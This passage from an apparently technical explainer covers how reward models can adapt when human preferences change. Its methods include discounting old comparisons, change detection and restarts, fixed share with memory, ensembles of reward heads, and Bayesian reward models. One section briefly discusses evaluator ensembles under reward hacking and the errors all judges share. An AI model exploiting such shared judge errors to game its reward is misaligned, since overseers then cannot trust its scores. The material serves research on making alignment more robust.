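- **Gradual change from helpfulness to safety.** The discounted method led by more than 10 points.
- **No change.** The two methods did equally well.

The method helps most with late changes because it gives recent comparisons more weight. If preferences switch at step 81, only 20% of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, but with γ = 0.95 those comparisons get about 65% of the total weight. Adding the time step to each prompt made little difference, so the model did not learn by itself to give recent data more weight.

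These results are encouraging, but the changes were artificial. In the tests on helpfulness and safety, Son and colleagues also set γ with a formula that used the true date of the change, which a developer wouldn't know. The exact value of γ may not matter much, because in a small synthetic test the final accuracy was about the same for any γ from 0.5 to 0.9.

Discounting also treats changes a developer should follow the same as changes they should resist. If the labels had shifted from favouring safety to favouring helpfulness, the same method would have taught the model to give safety less weight. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, describes the task as deciding which values to preserve, which to update and which to apply only in certain contexts. Some of the methods it covers give extra weight to earlier behaviour.

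### Restarting after a change

Restarting suits sudden changes. The learner runs a statistical test alongside its normal updates and resets its weights when the test detects a change. A classic test, CUSUM, published by E. S. Page in 1954, keeps a running total of the evidence for a change, with a minimum of zero.

In the two-hypothesis example, a projected floor does the same arithmetic as a change detector. B's log-odds can't fall below −4.595, and B takes the lead once the evidence for it adds up to 4.595. Lowering the floor raises the threshold for an alarm. The two methods differ when the learner doesn't know what the person's new behaviour will look like and has to estimate the old behaviour from past data.

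Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*, show how a missed change can hide the next one. Suppose the share of answers that favour A falls from 80% to 50% and later rises to 65%. If a learner missed the first change and has equally many answers from the 80% and 50% periods, its record averages 65%, so the second change looks like no change.

Their algorithm restarts only after changes that are large compared with the uncertainty in its current estimate, because ignoring a small or brief change does little harm, while restarting discards useful data. They proved that its total squared error grows at most in proportion to the number of stretches between changes times the logarithm of the number of rounds, which is close to the best any algorithm can guarantee. The theorem covers a learner that tracks the average of noisy numbers, which is a simpler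 task than inferring a reward.

Markovich and Puchkin built a detector that runs two learners side by side, one with exponential weights and one with fixed share. While nothing changes, the two have similar total losses. After a change, fixed share adapts and the gap between their losses widens. In the two-hypothesis example, the gap would grow by about 0.8 nats per answer once fixed share had caught up. When the detector signals a change, a household robot could ask its owner what has changed instead of resetting its weights on a guess.

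When preferences drift slowly, there may be no single change to detect, but the learner can restart on a schedule. In Hu, Yao and colleagues' *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026), the learner observes only the reward of the action it chose. Over T rounds with total drift P, restarting every Δ rounds gives a regret of roughly T/√Δ + ΔP, ignoring constants. A shorter restart period increases the first term because the learner starts from scratch more often, and a longer one increases the second because old data go out of date. If the drift is eight times as large, the best restart period is a quarter as long. If the drift is unknown, a second learner can choose the period by trial and error, but the guarantee is weaker.

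### Remembering hypotheses that used to work

People sometimes return to an earlier preference, such as cooking at home after a busy season of takeaways. Bousquet and Warmuth's method, described earlier, helps the hypothesis for that preference regain weight faster. With ten hypotheses and α = 0.02, fixed share guarantees each one a weight of 0.002. If the learner instead shares according to the average of its past weights, a hypothesis that had nearly all the weight for half the history gets about 0.01.

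A hypothesis that has never led is guaranteed much less weight. This guarantee comes from its share of the learner's starting weights, and after 1,000 rounds it can be as low as two in a million. The method therefore helps the learner return to old wishes faster but makes it slower to adopt new ones.

*Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (Robinson and Herbster, 2021) compares fixed share with methods that have memory, using an example with 500,000 experts, 4,000 rounds and 40 switches. Under logarithmic loss, fixed share's regret bound is about 762 nats. If the switches involve only two experts, the best earlier bound for an efficient method with memory is about 474. With 20 experts it rises to about 772, slightly worse than fixed share's. The paper's own method has a better bound than fixed share for any number of recurring experts up to 40. Its computation per round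 also doesn't grow with the history, whereas the original version with the best guarantee had to store every past set of weights.

### When the reward model is a neural network

All these methods need a list of hypotheses, but a neural reward model is a single network, with no separate entry for hypothesis B that a floor could protect. One substitute is to use an ensemble of several reward models and treat each one as a hypothesis. The models may share a backbone, the large network that reads the text, and differ only in a small "head" that turns the backbone's output into a score.

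Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, used a setting close to that of the two-hypothesis example. They attached 100 heads to a two-billion-parameter reward model and trained them on ordinary preference data. To adapt to a new user or task, they multiplied a head's weight by 1/e for each labelled example it got wrong. This is a form of Bayesian updating with no floor on the weights.

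On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the original model scored 88.4%. Averaging the heads equally lowered this to 87.1%, while reweighting them with ten examples raised it to 89.7%. Setting the floor as high as possible gives every head equal weight, so the lower score suggests that too high a floor would make a reward model less accurate. It doesn't show how a low floor would affect accuracy.

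Lee and colleagues also observed collapse. When they made the update at least ten times sharper, nearly all the weight went to one head and further examples helped little. At ten times sharper, a single mistake multiplies a head's weight by e^−10, or about 0.00005. They found a similar problem with logarithmic loss, which has no upper limit, so one mislabelled example can almost eliminate a good head. Counting mistakes limits the damage from any one example but not the total. At the original sharpness, a head that makes 20 more mistakes than its rival ends up with about two billionths of the rival's weight.

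Giving every head the same floor wouldn't necessarily give every view of what the person wants the same floor. If 90 heads share one view and ten share another, equal floors guarantee the first view nine times as much weight. No weighting, with or without a floor, helps once all the heads agree, so researchers try to keep them different. Lee and colleagues add a fixed, random network to each head, and *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a training penalty that pulls each head back towards its random starting point.

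### Errors that every member shares

Even a varied ensemble can be wrong in unison. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a shared part and an individual part. If the weights sum to 1, then

error of the weighted average = shared error + weighted average of individual errors

No choice of weights can change the shared error, so a floor can't either. Shared error also doesn't make the judges disagree, and disagreement is the usual sign of uncertainty. Afrin and Shihab proved that the judges' scores can't reveal shared error without an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

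They estimated that four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be higher, because they measured quality with another learned judge and show that noise in such a measure looks like error the judges share.

In another test, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and five judges chose the best. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems. The plain average of the judges picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, and the best single judge did so for 7.5%. None of the other weighting rules was reliably better than the plain average. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that the right weights depend on both how good each model is and how strongly the models' scores are correlated.

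### Bayesian reward models

A Bayesian reward model represents uncertainty without a list. In the version that *RewardUQ* tested, a fixed language model turns each response into a vector of numbers z, and the reward is θ·z, where θ is a vector the model learns. A bell-shaped belief about θ, known as a Laplace approximation, gives the reward a standard deviation of

√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), with H = λI + the sum of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ over all comparisons

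Here z⁺ and z⁻ belong to the preferred and rejected responses, and λ sets the strength of the starting belief.

No value of θ gets zero probability, but recovery after a long run of one-sided comparisons is as slow as under plain updating. Swapping z⁺ and z⁻ leaves H unchanged, so the model becomes more certain with every comparison, even one that contradicts all the earlier ones. The counterpart of a floor would be a minimum standard deviation in every direction, or a discount on the old terms in H.

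*RewardUQ* compared this model with two kinds of ensemble and with a method that randomly switches off parts of a network. No method was consistently best. The size of the underlying model and its earlier training mattered most, and larger models tended to be more overconfident. The comparison measured accuracy and calibration on fixed data, so it doesn't show how the methods behave when a language model is trained against them.

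Existing training methods mainly use this uncertainty for caution. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes several that score a response by a low estimate of its reward, so the language model learns to avoid responses whose reward is uncertain. This can reduce the harm from a wrong reward model, but it doesn't help correct the reward model.

A more radical option is to give up the fixed set of reward models. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that a set chosen in advance works poorly when preferences change, and proposes a model that infers the reward from a few recent examples in its input. Removing the examples of an old preference then immediately ends its influence. People's choices alone may not identify the reward, so the model also uses how long they took to choose.

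None of these studies tests a floor on the weights of reward models while a language model trains against them. Amazon's GAIA uses fixed share during training, but applies it to strategies for choosing data. Lee and colleagues reweight reward models, but they adapt once to a small batch of examples and leave continuous feedback to future work. The most direct test would run fixed share over Lee and colleagues' 100 heads, with a user's preferences changing partway through.
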